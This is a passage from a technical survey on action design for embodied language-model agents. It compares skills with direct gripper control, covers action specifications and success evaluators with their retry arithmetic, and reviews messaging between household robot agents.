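*Embodied Skill Bench* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a simulated robot arm. It uses 100 cases from LIBERO-Pro, a set of tabletop tasks: 25 tasks, each altered in four ways, for instance by rewording the instruction or changing the objects. Under direct control, the model moves the gripper by specifying its position and orientation. It can also check whether a pose is reachable and look up the depth of a point in the image.

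The benchmark's 250 skills include more than the kinds discussed so far. Only 133 move the robot, often by calling a trained vision-language-action policy. Another 20 interpret images, and 97 contain written advice on planning, checking or recovery. GPT-5.6 Sol selected a few skills for each case, and Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 received the same selections.

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate rose from 11% under direct control to 63% with skills only. Its average number of actions fell by 91%, to 2.4, its token use fell from 5.35 million to 0.80 million per case, and an attempt took 4.4 minutes. Kimi K3's success rate rose from 43% to 62% and Claude Opus 5's from 44% to 64%, but GPT-6 Astra's fell from 92% to 61%.

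| Actions available to GPT-6 Astra | Success | Actions | Tokens | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 92% | 16.6 | 2.30 million | 20.5 |
| Skills only | 61% | 2.2 | 0.56 million | 3.4 |
| Agent-Directed Reuse | 85% | 12.9 | 1.98 million | 18.1 |
| Small movements delegated to Jev | 81% | 20.9 | 1.14 million | 8.7 |

The figures are averages that include failed attempts. An action can be one gripper movement or a call that runs a trained policy for hundreds of simulator steps.

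Agent-Directed Reuse is the paper's version of mixed control. The model has the gripper commands and the selected skills, and may use, edit, combine or ignore the skills. The prompt also tells the model that its own reasoning may work better than the workflows the skills recommend. This mode therefore differs from skills-only control in both the available actions and the advice. With it, GPT-6 Astra recovered 24 of the 31 percentage points it had lost. The remaining gap of seven cases could be due to chance, since the experiment used a single random seed.

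In one case, the robot had to choose between two similar black bowls and put the one next to a small dish onto a plate. With skills only, the trained policy put the wrong bowl on the plate. GPT-6 Astra recognised the error and called the same skill again with more specific descriptions, but after six calls the right bowl was still beside the dish. Under Agent-Directed Reuse, GPT-6 Astra called the policy twice, saw that both bowls were still on the table, and took over with gripper commands. It finished after ten actions and 5.8 minutes, whereas direct control took 34 minutes.

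Across all 100 cases, Agent-Directed Reuse saved only 12% of the time. A stricter order of attempts might save more. If the robot always tried skills first and used direct control only after a failure, the average time would be about

3.4 + 0.39 × 20.5 ≈ 11.4 minutes,

because skills failed in 39% of cases. This estimate assumes that a failed attempt leaves the scene recoverable and that the cases where skills fail take no longer than usual under direct control. It also assumes that the robot knows when it has failed. EmbodiedSkillBench tells the agent the official task status after each action, but a robot in someone's kitchen would have to judge that for itself.

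### Has the stronger model internalised the skills?

*Embodied Skill Bench* suggests that GPT-6 Astra did worse with skills because it had already learned many of the abilities they provide. That would explain why the skills were unnecessary, but not why removing the gripper commands lowered its performance so much. A simpler explanation is that the selected skills can complete only about 60% of the cases, whichever model calls them.

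The results fit this second explanation well. The four agents' success rates ranged from 11% to 92% under direct control but only from 61% to 64% with skills only, so a skills-only test would have made them look equally capable. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate in two of the four task groups (67.9% in one group and 79.2% in the other) and differed by one case in each of the other two. If the skills limit success in this way, GPT-6 Astra's success rate could fall much further than the others'.

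GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate also varied with how its skills were chosen, from 36% to 77% across five methods. The lowest scores came from automatic searches that matched skills to the wording of each task. For the task of putting a wine bottle on top of a drawer, one search returned three relevant pieces of advice but no skill that could move the arm. The agent took no action and stopped after about half a minute. The same search left the agent without an action skill in seven of the 100 cases, and it failed all seven.

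The best result, 77%, came from ten skills based on *Harness VLA* (2026), which uses a trained policy only when the robot has to make contact with an object. That policy alone succeeded on only 50.0% of LIBERO-Pro. The other skills move the gripper to a point, rotate it, and open or close it, and would count as primitive actions in most of the setups described earlier. The best "skills-only" agent was therefore close to mixed control, which made it slower. Its attempts averaged 14.1 minutes, compared with 4.4 for the original selection.

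An agent limited by its skills may still have internalised abilities. But experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Astra hasn't simply learned the same motor patterns as a trained policy. Its success rate was 58% with gripper targets eight steps ahead, but 40% when it had to specify each of the eight steps itself. Wu and colleagues attribute the model's strength mainly to judging where things are, but caution that it may also have some implicit knowledge of movement, and that difficulty writing out the numbers could explain part of the gap.

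Giving GPT-6 Astra the ten skills that took GPT-5.6 Sol to 77% could separate the explanations. If its success also rose well above 61%, the original selection of skills was holding it back. *Embodied Skill Bench* doesn't report that test. All its results come from one simulator and one seed, so the narrowness of the 61% to 64% range may be partly luck, but the 31-point drop is too large to dismiss as luck.

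GPT-6 Astra's 92% also depends on the setup. In *From Reasoning to Action*, Espinola, Zhang and Xiang (2026) tested it on LIBERO-10, ten longer tasks from the family that LIBERO-Pro alters. It succeeded 44% of the time with two small camera images and a command to move the gripper, but no depth lookup and no signal that the task was complete. In EmbodiedSkillBench's altered versions of those longer tasks, it reached 70.8% under direct control. The tasks and limits differ, so the gap doesn't measure the value of the depth lookup alone. Still, if a designer removes sensing tools, skills may help a model that seemed not to need them.

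A model that is strong in one setup also doesn't always make good use of skills in another. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had eight models write robot programs from a library of skills and revise them twice after seeing the results. At its highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 improved from 45% to 74%, and 24% of its first program was new code written for the task. GPT-6 Astra improved only from 43% to 48%. It was one of four models that wrote 4% to 7% new code and relied mostly on the skills as supplied. The researchers conclude that expert-written skills confine weaker models, while stronger models build on them. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra was one of the weaker models, although it did well with gripper commands elsewhere.

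### Knowing when to use a skill

When an agent has both primitive actions and skills, its performance depends on how well the model chooses between them. Wu and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra decide at each step whether to move a robot arm itself or hand control to a trained policy. Its success rate fell from 90% to 58%, while the average run shortened from 10.5 minutes to 4.4. The model delegated most actions, even when the policy was unreliable. In Anthropic's tests with another arm, Claude Mythos Preview did the opposite and overrode a competent policy too often.

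When the policy instead proposed every action and GPT-6 Astra corrected it before the arm moved, success rose from 58% to 97%. That was only four more successes in 60 runs than when the model worked alone, which could be chance, and runs took 14.8 minutes. The model was better at improving a proposed movement than at predicting whether the policy would succeed. Wu and colleagues suggest that it might delegate better if it had seen examples of the policy's successes and failures, or had an estimate of the policy's confidence.

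Smaller skills make delegation less risky. In one EmbodiedSkillBench setup, GPT-6 Astra chose a nearby target for the gripper, and a specialised model called Jev made the small movements to reach it. Jev chose a direction for each axis and whether to open, hold or close the gripper. It returned control when the gripper reached the target, stopped making progress or reached its step limit. In the bowl case, GPT-6 Astra detected that the first grasp had picked up nothing, chose a lower target and succeeded on the next try. Over all 100 cases, this arrangement had a success rate 20 percentage points higher than the original skills and took less than half as long as direct control.

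A model can also learn to choose between levels. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a Minecraft agent on examples of several kinds of action. It learned to produce all of them, but its choices among them were largely arbitrary. They then trained it by reinforcement learning to maximise

E[r(τ) − λ l(τ)],

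where r(τ) is 1 if the attempt τ succeeds and 0 otherwise, l(τ) is the number of tokens the model produces, and λ sets the cost of each token. If a skill and a long series of key presses both complete the task, the skill earns more. If the skill fails, its low cost doesn't make up for the lost reward. The agent trained on 30 tasks and then outperformed agents with a fixed kind of action on a benchmark of more than 800.

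### OpenHA: matching the action to the task

The benchmark came from OpenHA, an earlier Minecraft project in which Wang and colleagues compared several kinds of action. They started each agent from the same 7-billion-parameter model. For the first four kinds in the table, a separate network turned the model's output into key presses and mouse movements. For the last, the model wrote these itself.

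| What the model outputs | Moving and gathering | Crafting through menus | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verb and a point in the image | 37.1% | 6.7% | 26.5% |
| A movement, such as "go forward" | 27.4% | 0.0% | 4.3% |
| A learned code for a stretch of movement | 24.4% | 3.0% | 8.5% |
| A named skill, such as "chop down trees" | 11.3% | 6.3% | 6.5% |
| Keyboard and mouse commands | 27.0% | 25.8% | 10.0% |

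Pointing at a target worked best for gathering and combat, where the agent can usually see what it needs to reach. Keyboard and mouse commands did far better for crafting, which requires precise clicks on small menu items. Movement phrases such as "go forward" can't specify which item to click, and the agent that used them failed every crafting task.

There are exceptions to these averages. The agent with movement phrases killed a sheep in nearly every attempt, and the one with named skills chopped down trees 95% of the time. Each was the best of the first four agents at that task. A low average may also be due to a weak executing network rather than a bad kind of action. The agent that wrote its own keyboard and mouse commands trained on more than twice as many tokens as the others.

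Wang and colleagues also trained one model on several kinds of action. When it used keyboard and mouse commands, it won 31.9% of combat tasks, compared with 10.0% for the model trained on those commands alone. The researchers told it which kind to use, so the result supports mixed training but doesn't show whether the model can choose for itself. The table suggests a reason for the household robot to keep different kinds of action for different steps. A named skill may be enough to drive to the kitchen, but pressing a small button on the microwave may need a point in the image or a gripper command.

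### A procedure for choosing, and for choosing again

1. **List the errands and their gaps.** For each step, name the skill that covers it and note where none does. Include awkward cases, such as a closed cupboard or a mug lying on its side. If the tests contain no gaps, they can't show what the primitives are worth.

2. **Run all three designs on the same errands.** Keep the model, camera images, sensing tools and limits the same, and change only the list of actions and its descriptions. Use several random seeds, and record successes, damage, tokens and minutes. Enforce speed and position limits beneath both skills and primitives, as Espinola and colleagues do, so that switching to primitives doesn't bypass them.

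3. **Pick the cheapest design that succeeds often enough.** Skills only is usually the first to consider, provided the library covers the errands and the robot can fail safely. Use mixed control if it recovers successes that skills alone lose. If direct control still succeeds much more often than both, use it where the user can tolerate the wait.

4. **Read the failed runs under mixed control.** If the agent keeps calling a skill that doesn't work, make the skills smaller, report when a call has had no effect, or limit repeated calls. If it uses long series of primitives where a skill would do, improve the skill descriptions or train the model to choose.

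5. **Remove one family of skills at a time.** Repeat the runs with and without primitives. This shows which missing skills the model can replace before a user discovers a gap.

6. **Repeat the comparison when the model changes.** Test the new model with all three designs on the original errands. If it does better under direct control but no better with skills only, the library is probably holding it back, and a second set of skills can check this. Restore the primitives or improve the library before concluding that the new model is no better than the old one. Repeat the comparison after a major change to the skills or sensing tools too, since either can reverse the result.

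## Specifying when an action starts, stops and counts as done

CodeHack can report to the model when a skill returns without making a move, as `explore` did in the NetHack vault, because NetHack keeps a move count. If the household robot calls `pick(mug_2)` and the gripper closes beside the mug, the kitchen provides no comparable signal that the pick failed. The designer has to define a successful pick, and the harness needs a way to check the scene against that definition.

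### A specification for `pick(mug_2)`

A complete specification gives the action's name, its arguments and their types, the conditions under which it may start, its expected effect, a stopping rule, a time limit, and the report it returns. The numbers in this invented example would suit one particular arm:

```
name         pick
arguments    object: reference to a detected object   = mug_2
             approach: "top", "side" or "auto"        = "auto"
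start if     a camera saw mug_2 in the last 10 seconds
             the arm can reach mug_2 without a collision
             the gripper is empty
effect       the gripper holds mug_2
             mug_2 is at least 5 cm above the counter
             no other object has fallen or tipped over
stop when    the effect has held for 1 second, or
             three grasps have failed, or
             mug_2 is out of reach, or
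             the contact force exceeds the arm's limit
time limit   30 seconds
report       status: succeeded, failed, not started,
                     timed out or unknown
             reason, evidence, time taken, movement made
```

The start conditions and the stopping rule correspond to I and β in the options framework. An option doesn't separately state its expected effect, but `pick` needs to because it can stop after either success or failure. For example, it stops when it has grasped the mug, but also when the mug rolls out of reach.

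The effect should describe the scene rather than the motion. "The gripper has closed" is true even when the gripper is holding nothing, though it is easy to check. The condition on other objects rules out a pick that sweeps `mug_1` off the counter to get `mug_2`. The harness reports "unknown" when the camera images don't show whether the action succeeded.

### Exit codes for physical actions

When a computer program finishes, the operating system gives its caller an exit code, a number that normally indicates success or failure. A program that fails usually prints an error message too, so a coding agent can run a test, read the result and fix the fault. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents*, point out that software engineers built these signals over decades and the physical world has no equivalent. A vision-language-action policy produces movements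 without signalling that it has finished, and a closed gripper may or may not be holding the cup.

Their harness, Thea, supplies the missing signal with an evaluator, a separate vision-language model that checks the scene after every manipulation. Each of Thea's actions has a description of when to use it and what must be true first. It also has a post-condition, a few sentences on how the scene should look if the call succeeded. The evaluator receives the current camera images and the post-condition, and returns a status, the evidence for it and, if the action failed, a reason.

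The harness runs the evaluator automatically, so the model can't skip it. The model has no access to the post-condition, and the evaluator has no access to the model's reasoning or its account of what it did. Wang and colleagues separate the model from the evaluator because language models are unreliable at evaluating their own work and tend to be biased in its favour.

The timing of the check depends on what controls the arm. A generated program ends by itself, so the evaluator only has to decide whether it succeeded or failed. A vision-language-action policy may never stop, so the evaluator checks it after each segment of movement and can also report that the action is still in progress. A step budget limits the whole run.

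In one example, the evaluator reports that a bottle is still on the table, the gripper closed without lifting it, and the robot stopped too far away. The model can then move the base closer before trying again. A report of only "failed" could also mean that the gripper had missed the bottle or dropped it, which would each need a different correction.

A confirmed success also updates Thea's scene graph, a stored record of objects, their positions and their relations. If the evaluator wrongly accepted a failed pick, the graph would show `mug_2` in the gripper while the mug was still on the counter. The model might then send the robot to the user without the mug.

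### How well Thea's evaluator works

Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator, which runs on the model Qwen3.7-Plus, on 90 moments from recordings of three robots. The moments were split equally between 30 after a success, 30 during an action and 30 after a failure that the robot hadn't recovered from. Two people labelled each moment using the full recording. The evaluator was right 93.3% of the time. It recognised every success, but also called 2 of the failures and 4 of the unfinished actions successful. Such errors make the robot skip a needed retry or end an action too early. Because the test included only 30 failures, the true share of failures that the evaluator misses could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 22%.

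They also compared Thea with five other systems on a wheeled two-armed robot. The tasks were to put one object in a basket, to put every object on a table in a basket, and to fetch an object from one table and deliver it to another. Each system had 20 trials of each basket task. All but one, a trained policy that can't take language instructions, also had 15 trials of the delivery task. People judged the outcomes from recordings, independently of the evaluator.

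Thea had the highest success rate on all three tasks. Its lead was small with one object and grew as the tasks became longer. Three of the other systems were trained policies, which didn't recover from a failure partway through a task. The other two followed the designs of CaP-X and SayCan and used the same tools as Thea, so better grasping doesn't explain its lead over them. But Thea also manages the model's context and memory differently, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of this from that of the evaluator.

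### What an evaluator adds to retries

Wang and colleagues derive a formula for the value of checking and retrying. Suppose an attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and the evaluator judges any attempt correctly with probability α. The harness tries again whenever the evaluator reports a failure, up to k attempts. Each attempt then has four possible outcomes:

| | Evaluator reports success | Evaluator reports failure |
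|---|---|---|
| Attempt succeeded | pα: the robot moves on | p(1 − α): needless retry |
| Attempt failed | (1 − p)(1 − α): the robot moves on with the step undone | (1 − p)α: useful retry |

The probability of a retry is the sum of the right-hand column:

r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α.

For the step to succeed on attempt j, the evaluator must have ordered a retry j − 1 times, with probability rʲ⁻¹, and must then accept a real success, with probability pα. Adding up the k possible attempts gives

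p\* = pα(1 + r + r² + … + rᵏ⁻¹) = pα(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r).

If all n steps have the same p, the whole task succeeds with probability (p\*)ⁿ.

With p = 0.85, α = 0.9 and k = 5, the retry probability is r = 0.085 + 0.135 = 0.22. Each step then succeeds with probability

p\* = 0.765 × (1 − 0.22⁵)/0.78 ≈ 0.980.

A ten-step task succeeds about 82% of the time, compared with about 20% (0.85¹⁰) without retries. Two attempts per step would give 50%, three would give 74%, and unlimited attempts would still give only about 82%. Nearly all the remaining losses come from failed steps that the evaluator accepted as successful, which more attempts can't recover.

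The result depends heavily on the evaluator. With the same p and k, the formula gives:

| Evaluator accuracy α | One step | Ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluator or retries | 85.0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 82.3% | 14% |
| 0.6 | 88.2% | 28% |
| 0.77 | 94.7% | 58% |
| 0.9 | 98.0% | 82% |
| 1 | 99.99% | 99.9% |

At 0.5, the evaluator is as likely to reject a success as a failure, so retrying does not help, and the robot sometimes uses all five attempts without an accepted success.

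Two of the other accuracies in the table come from *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a broader test in which 13 vision-language judges assessed 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best judge averaged 0.77 in balanced accuracy, the mean of its accuracy on successes and on failures. The judges did very well when an object's visible movement showed whether an attempt had succeeded, but none exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks, where success depends on contact between parts. Thea's tasks mostly involve moving objects and opening drawers, which may help explain its evaluator's higher score.

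Training an evaluator to judge success may not improve its judgments on unfamiliar robots. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained one on 52,598 records of robot attempts, and it reached 95.2% balanced accuracy on new episodes from one model of robot. On robots and laboratories absent from its training, it was no better at ranking successes above failures than the model it started from. A designer therefore needs to test the evaluator on the robot and tasks it will judge.

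### When the evaluator's errors lean one way

Thea's formula uses a single α, although evaluators often make one kind of error more than the other. The FailBench judges tended to report success when the evidence was ambiguous. *OSCAR* (2026) compares GPT-5's verdicts with human labels on 100 clips of real robots and finds the opposite tendency. GPT-5 agreed with the human labels on 78 clips, but it rejected about a third of real successes and accepted 10% of failures.

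Replacing α with separate accuracies for successes (s) and failures (f) gives

p\* = ps(1 − rᵏ)/(1 − r), where r = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f.

With GPT-5's values, s = 0.66 and f = 0.90, the ten-step task succeeds about 67% of the time. If the two values were swapped, it would succeed about 52% of the time, because the judge would miss more failures. However, the robot makes about 1.7 attempts per step with the stricter judge, against 1.2 with the lenient one. A needless retry can also do harm that the formula ignores, for instance if the robot opens its gripper to try again and drops a mug it was already holding.

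The formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before, and that the plan stays fixed. Wang and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound for a well-designed harness, since the agent can use the reason for a failure to improve its next attempt or change its plan. But a retry can repeat the same mistake, like the alignment failures in the study by Du and colleagues, and it can't bring back an object that has fallen out of reach. Evaluator errors may also repeat, because a camera angle that hides a failed grasp once will probably hide it again. The formula is more useful for comparing evaluators than for predicting how often a robot will finish its errand.

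### Reports during an action: HoloAgent-0

A thirty-second skill can go wrong well before it returns, so *HoloAgent-0* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has skills report while they run. The framework plans tasks for several kinds of robot and calls each robot's abilities through a common interface. A call such as `pick(object=mug)` has a name, typed parameters, preconditions, references to its targets, and expected effects. The software that carries out the call sends back its progress, success or type of failure, confidence, delay, and whether it can recover.

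For manipulation, the reports can cover a missing or moved object, a failed grasp, a pose the arm can't reach, a likely collision, low policy confidence, or a need for user confirmation. If the second robot carries `mug_2` away during the drive to the counter, a report that the mug is missing lets the planner revise the plan before the arm reaches for an empty spot.

These reports come from the software doing the work, so they miss the errors that it can't detect. HoloAgent-0 has a separate layer that verifies outcomes, and its navigation skill uses a vision-language model to confirm the target in a camera view before committing to it. In tests in real apartments, the robot came within a metre of the goal 97.7% of the time with its first choice of target, compared with 92.0% for an earlier system with a similar memory. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate manipulation on real robots but don't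 measure how often whole tasks succeed, so the value of the manipulation reports is untested.

### Errors in choosing and ordering actions

*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies the errors in plans that 18 language models wrote for household tasks in two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. The table applies the paper's main error types to the mug errand and shows which part of a specification can catch each one.

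| Error | Example | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented object or action | `pick(mug_7)` when the robot has found three mugs | Name and argument types |
| Wrong number of arguments | `pick()` | Argument list |
| Action that the object doesn't allow | `open(mug_2)` | Argument types or start conditions |
| Missing step | `pick(mug_3)` while its cupboard is shut | Start conditions |
| Wrong order | `hand_over()` before `pick(mug_2)` | Start conditions |
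| Extra step | `open(cupboard)` when it is already open | A check whether the effect already holds |

The models in that study are from December 2023 to September 2024, so its error rates are now outdated. When asked for a sequence of actions, GPT-4o left out a necessary step in 15% of VirtualHome tasks and 36% of BEHAVIOR tasks. It invented objects or actions in only 2% of VirtualHome tasks and 1% of BEHAVIOR tasks. The reasoning model o1-preview left out steps in only 6% of BEHAVIOR tasks, but invented objects or actions in 11.5% of VirtualHome tasks.

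Missing steps often came from an overlooked condition, such as having to open a container before taking something out. According to the project site for *Embodied Agent Interface*, an agent can soak a rag only if it is holding the rag, it is next to the sink and the tap is on. If the harness checks these conditions and reports which one is false, the model can identify the step it left out.

Invented terms also appear in goals. In an example from *HEAL* (2025), a model gave a chair the state "arranged", although the simulator allowed only clean, free, grabbed and occupied. A harness can reject such a term immediately, but the agent may not learn from the rejection. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes agents in text-based environments that kept calling an action by its old name after the researchers had renamed it. They got stuck in loops even though they had a list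 of valid actions and received repeated corrections. A designer who renames a skill can avoid this by keeping the old name as an alias for the new one.

Start conditions that are too strict make the robot refuse picks it could have made, while conditions that are too loose let the arm set off for a mug it can't reach. When Li and colleagues also asked the models to write conditions and effects, the models tended to leave out required object states and to include too many in the effects. A person should check such drafts, though newer models may write better ones.

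A benchmark can define success too narrowly. In *Embodied Agents Take Control*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a model to help review 63 failed object searches by Claude Opus 5.5, and found that the target was in view in 39 of them. The benchmark counted a search as successful only if the agent stopped within a metre of a marked viewpoint, and some of the objects had no markings.

### Failures inside larger actions

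Li and colleagues' error types describe plans in simulators where a valid action has its intended effect. A skill that runs for hundreds of movements can also fail after the agent calls it correctly.

An action may return without doing anything, as `explore` did in the vault, so its report should include the movement measured by the robot's sensors. In the navigation study by Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, the `step` action reported only the movement the model had requested. When a real robot dog turned less than requested, the agent could continue in the wrong direction without detecting the error.

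An action may also stop too late. A `pick` that tests only whether the mug has risen may keep squeezing after the mug has slipped, until the time limit ends it. A shorter limit wastes less time but may interrupt a slow grasp that was about to work. Checks during the action let the designer keep a long limit and still stop a failed grasp early.

Most seriously, a skill may report success when it has failed. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) examines simulated episodes already flagged as successes. The robot had failed in 238 of 500 such episodes where it had to transfer an object, and in 159 of 500 where it had to insert one. These rates apply to those two set-ups, in which the object's position and friction varied, but they show why a skill's own success flag needs an outside check.

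Smaller actions, programs, sensing and communication have their own typical failures:

| Kind of action | Typical failures | What the specification should require |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | The robot moves less than requested, or an obstacle blocks it | Measured movement and contact |
| Skill | It returns without acting, stops too late or reports a false success | Checks during the action and an independent verdict |
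| Program | It crashes halfway, or relies on an object position that has changed | A report for each call, and a check of start conditions before each |
| Sensing | It identifies the wrong object or returns an old position | Confidence and time of observation |
| Communicative | No reply arrives, or the reply doesn't settle the matter | A time limit and a separate status for "no answer" |

A good report helps only if the model uses it. *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools* (2026) analyses the errors of agents that could call extra tools on EmbodiedBench. In the benchmark's two sets of household tasks, ignoring a tool's output accounted for 47% and 43% of the errors. In navigation and arm control, the agents more often failed to call a tool they needed, which accounted for 36% and 45% of the errors. For checks that matter on every action, the harness should run the tool itself,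 as Thea does with its evaluator, and block the next call if that call's start conditions are false.

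## Adding messages between agents

The household robot can learn from an evaluator whether its gripper is holding a mug, but not what the second robot has seen in the study. If the second robot has driven past a mug on the desk, a one-sentence message could save the first robot from searching the house. A wrong message could make the first robot stop searching too early.

Experiments have found that letting agents exchange messages can greatly raise or lower their success rate. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) let two simulated household agents talk to each other, and the pair's success rate fell from 71% to 53%. In *MECoBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stopped a pair of agents from exchanging messages, and the pair's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 82% to 18%.

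### Why shared observations simplify planning

The standard model of such a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Li, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Learn as Individuals, Evolve as a Team*, set it up for household tasks as follows. The house is in some state s. On each turn, agent i receives an observation oᵢ, which covers only part of the state, and chooses an action aᵢ. The actions of all N agents together determine the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, …, a_N) of the next state. The agents share one reward, R(s), which measures how much of the team's goal is complete. The process is decentralised because each agent's policy can use only that agent's own history of observations, hᵢ:

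aᵢ = πᵢ(hᵢ).

Sending a message counts as an action, and receiving one is part of the next observation.

Planning for such a team is hard because the best action for one robot depends on what the other has seen. A single planner can summarise everything observed so far as a set of probabilities for where the mug is, and plan from that. Two robots with different observations have different summaries, and neither robot can see the other's. The planner therefore has to choose an action for every history each robot might experience, and evaluate both robots' choices together.

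The number of policy combinations grows very fast. Suppose each robot has three possible actions, acts three times, and receives one of two observations between actions. Each robot can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 histories, so it has 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. Two robots then have about 4.8 million pairs of policies. If each robot acts five times, there are about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür cite a proof that planning for two or more such agents is NEXP-complete. In the worst case, known methods need time that grows as an exponential of an exponential of the problem's size. Planning for one agent with partial observations is PSPACE-complete, which is still hard but needs only a polynomial amount of memory.

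If each robot tells the other everything it observes before either chooses its next action, both have the same joint history, (h₁, h₂). Each can then calculate the same plan for the pair and carry out its own part, so the robots can act as if a single planner controlled both. This works only if sending messages carries no penalty and the messages arrive in time, contain everything relevant and are true.

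Without messages, the success rate on some tasks is limited however capable the agents are. Suppose the first robot is holding the mug, and only the second robot heard whether the user wants it in the bedroom or the study. The first robot sees the same thing in both cases, so it goes to the bedroom with the same probability q in both. It is right with probability q if the user wants the mug in the bedroom and 1 − q if the user wants it in the study. If the two cases are equally likely, the average is 1/2 whatever q is. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan et al., 2026) uses the general form of this argument to build tasks in which agents can't do better than chance without communicating.

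### Cost, recipients, timing and format

A message can replace a physical action, as in Seo and colleagues' model, or accompany one. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür tried both. In one design, an agent that sends a message doesn't move that turn. In the other, the model returns a required action and an optional message together. Liu and colleagues use a separate phase, in which every agent may send a message before any of them acts. Counting every message as one turn is crude, since a long message takes more time than a short one.

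Most of these systems broadcast each message to all other agents. A designer can instead appoint a leader, which collects reports and gives each agent one instruction per turn. In tests by Liu and colleagues, a pair of agents running Gemma4-31B completed three more tasks out of 96 with a leader in each of two settings, but used more tokens. In larger teams, the leader became a bottleneck and broadcasting became more competitive.

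Messages can also go out of date, since someone may move the mug before a delayed message arrives. In the PARTNR setup of Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, the partner sees a message when its model next plans, and an arriving message prompts it to plan again. Agents can instead talk only at the start. *LLawCo* (Zhou, Gan and Cherian, 2026) tested three rounds of discussion followed by silence. For each of four models, the success rate was within four percentage points of the rate when messages were allowed at any time.

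The message format affects how long the model spends writing. Zhu and colleagues compared free text, JSON (a format with named fields) and a compact notation for sequences of skills. Small trained models completed all 128 test cases with each format. The median time to agree on a plan was 7.1 seconds with free text, 7.1 with JSON and 2.3 with the compact notation. JSON saved almost no time because the model still had to write about as many tokens as with free text.

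A short message can leave out something the partner needs. Huang, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *What Should Agents Say?*, split the documents needed to answer a question between two text-only agents. Passing on only a conclusion worked poorly, because the partner also needed the evidence and had to know what was still missing. Their message format has fields for the action taken or needed next, the evidence for it, and the result. With Qwen3-32B, agents using this format scored 61.5 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers on one benchmark and used 4,821 tokens per question, while agents that kept their full free-text conversation scored 50.1 and used 8,857 tokens. These tests involved no robots, but two robots that have each searched half of a house face a similar problem.

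Agents can also write to a shared memory instead of sending messages. Liu and colleagues found that this used far fewer tokens and improved success when agents could work independently. Shared memory did worse when agents had to meet and hand over objects, which requires more precise timing.

### PARTNR with and without dialogue

In the original PARTNR benchmark, Chang and colleagues found that people solved 93% of the household tasks, while language models without hidden simulator information solved 30%. Pairs of people did better than one person alone.

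PARTNR had no action for sending messages, and Dongre and Hakkani-Tür added one. They paired a four-legged robot with a humanoid, each controlled by a separate language-model planner. Both could explore, open containers, and pick up and place objects, but only the humanoid could clean, fill, pour, or switch things on and off. They started in different rooms, and each kept a private record of the rooms, furniture and objects it had seen. All the skills were oracle skills, and each episode was limited to 10,000 simulator steps.

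The main tests used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in five conditions. Agents were silent in one condition, and the other four varied whether messages had a cost or were free and whether the prompt told agents to use them sparingly or often.

| Messages | Success | Share of task completed | Duplicated actions | Messages per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Costed, sparing | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 3.8 |
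| Costed, encouraged | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 4.2 |
| Free, sparing | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.22 | 13.4 |
| Free, encouraged | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 19.2 |

The duplication figure is how often the two agents chose the same action on the same object when both were choosing a new action at the same time. It leaves out all other moments, so a value of 0.94 doesn't mean that 94% of all their work was duplicated.

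Messages almost eliminated duplication, but the agents finished fewer tasks. Duplication may have done little harm, since the step budget was generous and one of two agents heading for the same object would usually get it. The steps spent on messages can't explain the drop. Agents sent about four messages per episode when each took a step. When messages took no steps, agents sent over three times as many and succeeded even less often.

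Costed messages also lowered success with two other models, by 37 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 with Mistral Large. All three models date from 2024, so the sizes of these drops are a poor guide to current models.

The number of episodes is also uncertain. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür give 100 in the text and 80 in the caption to the main results, explaining that they excluded 20 that didn't end properly in at least one of the talking conditions. The printed success rates fit neither number, but all five fit 51 episodes, with 36, 27, 24, 21 and 20 successes. If that is the true number, the drop from silence to costed messages amounts to nine tasks.

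### Measuring what a message adds

To find out why talking didn't help, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür measured how much of each message was new to its receiver. Let Vₛ be the set of things the sender has seen, Vᵣ the set the receiver has seen, and μ(m) the set of things that message m names. The message's information novelty is

IN(m) = |μ(m) ∩ (Vₛ \ Vᵣ)| / |μ(m)|,

the share of named things that the sender has seen and the receiver hasn't. A message that names four things, two of them seen only by the sender, scores 0.5.

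Most of what the agents named had no such value:

| Who had seen the thing named | Costed messages | Free messages |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 110 | 95 |
| Only the sender | 59 | 31 |
| Only the receiver | 5 | 4 |
| Neither agent | 337 | 245 |

In the conditions where agents could talk, 60% to 69% of the things they named were things neither agent had seen. Only 12% of mentions in costed messages, and 8% in free ones, told the receiver about something that only the sender had seen.

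These counts come from a program that searches for the simulator's exact object names, such as `counter_68`, so it misses phrases like "the lamp", which were common in free messages. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür had another language model check 60 messages. It found about three times as many mentions, 82% of which were of things neither agent had seen.

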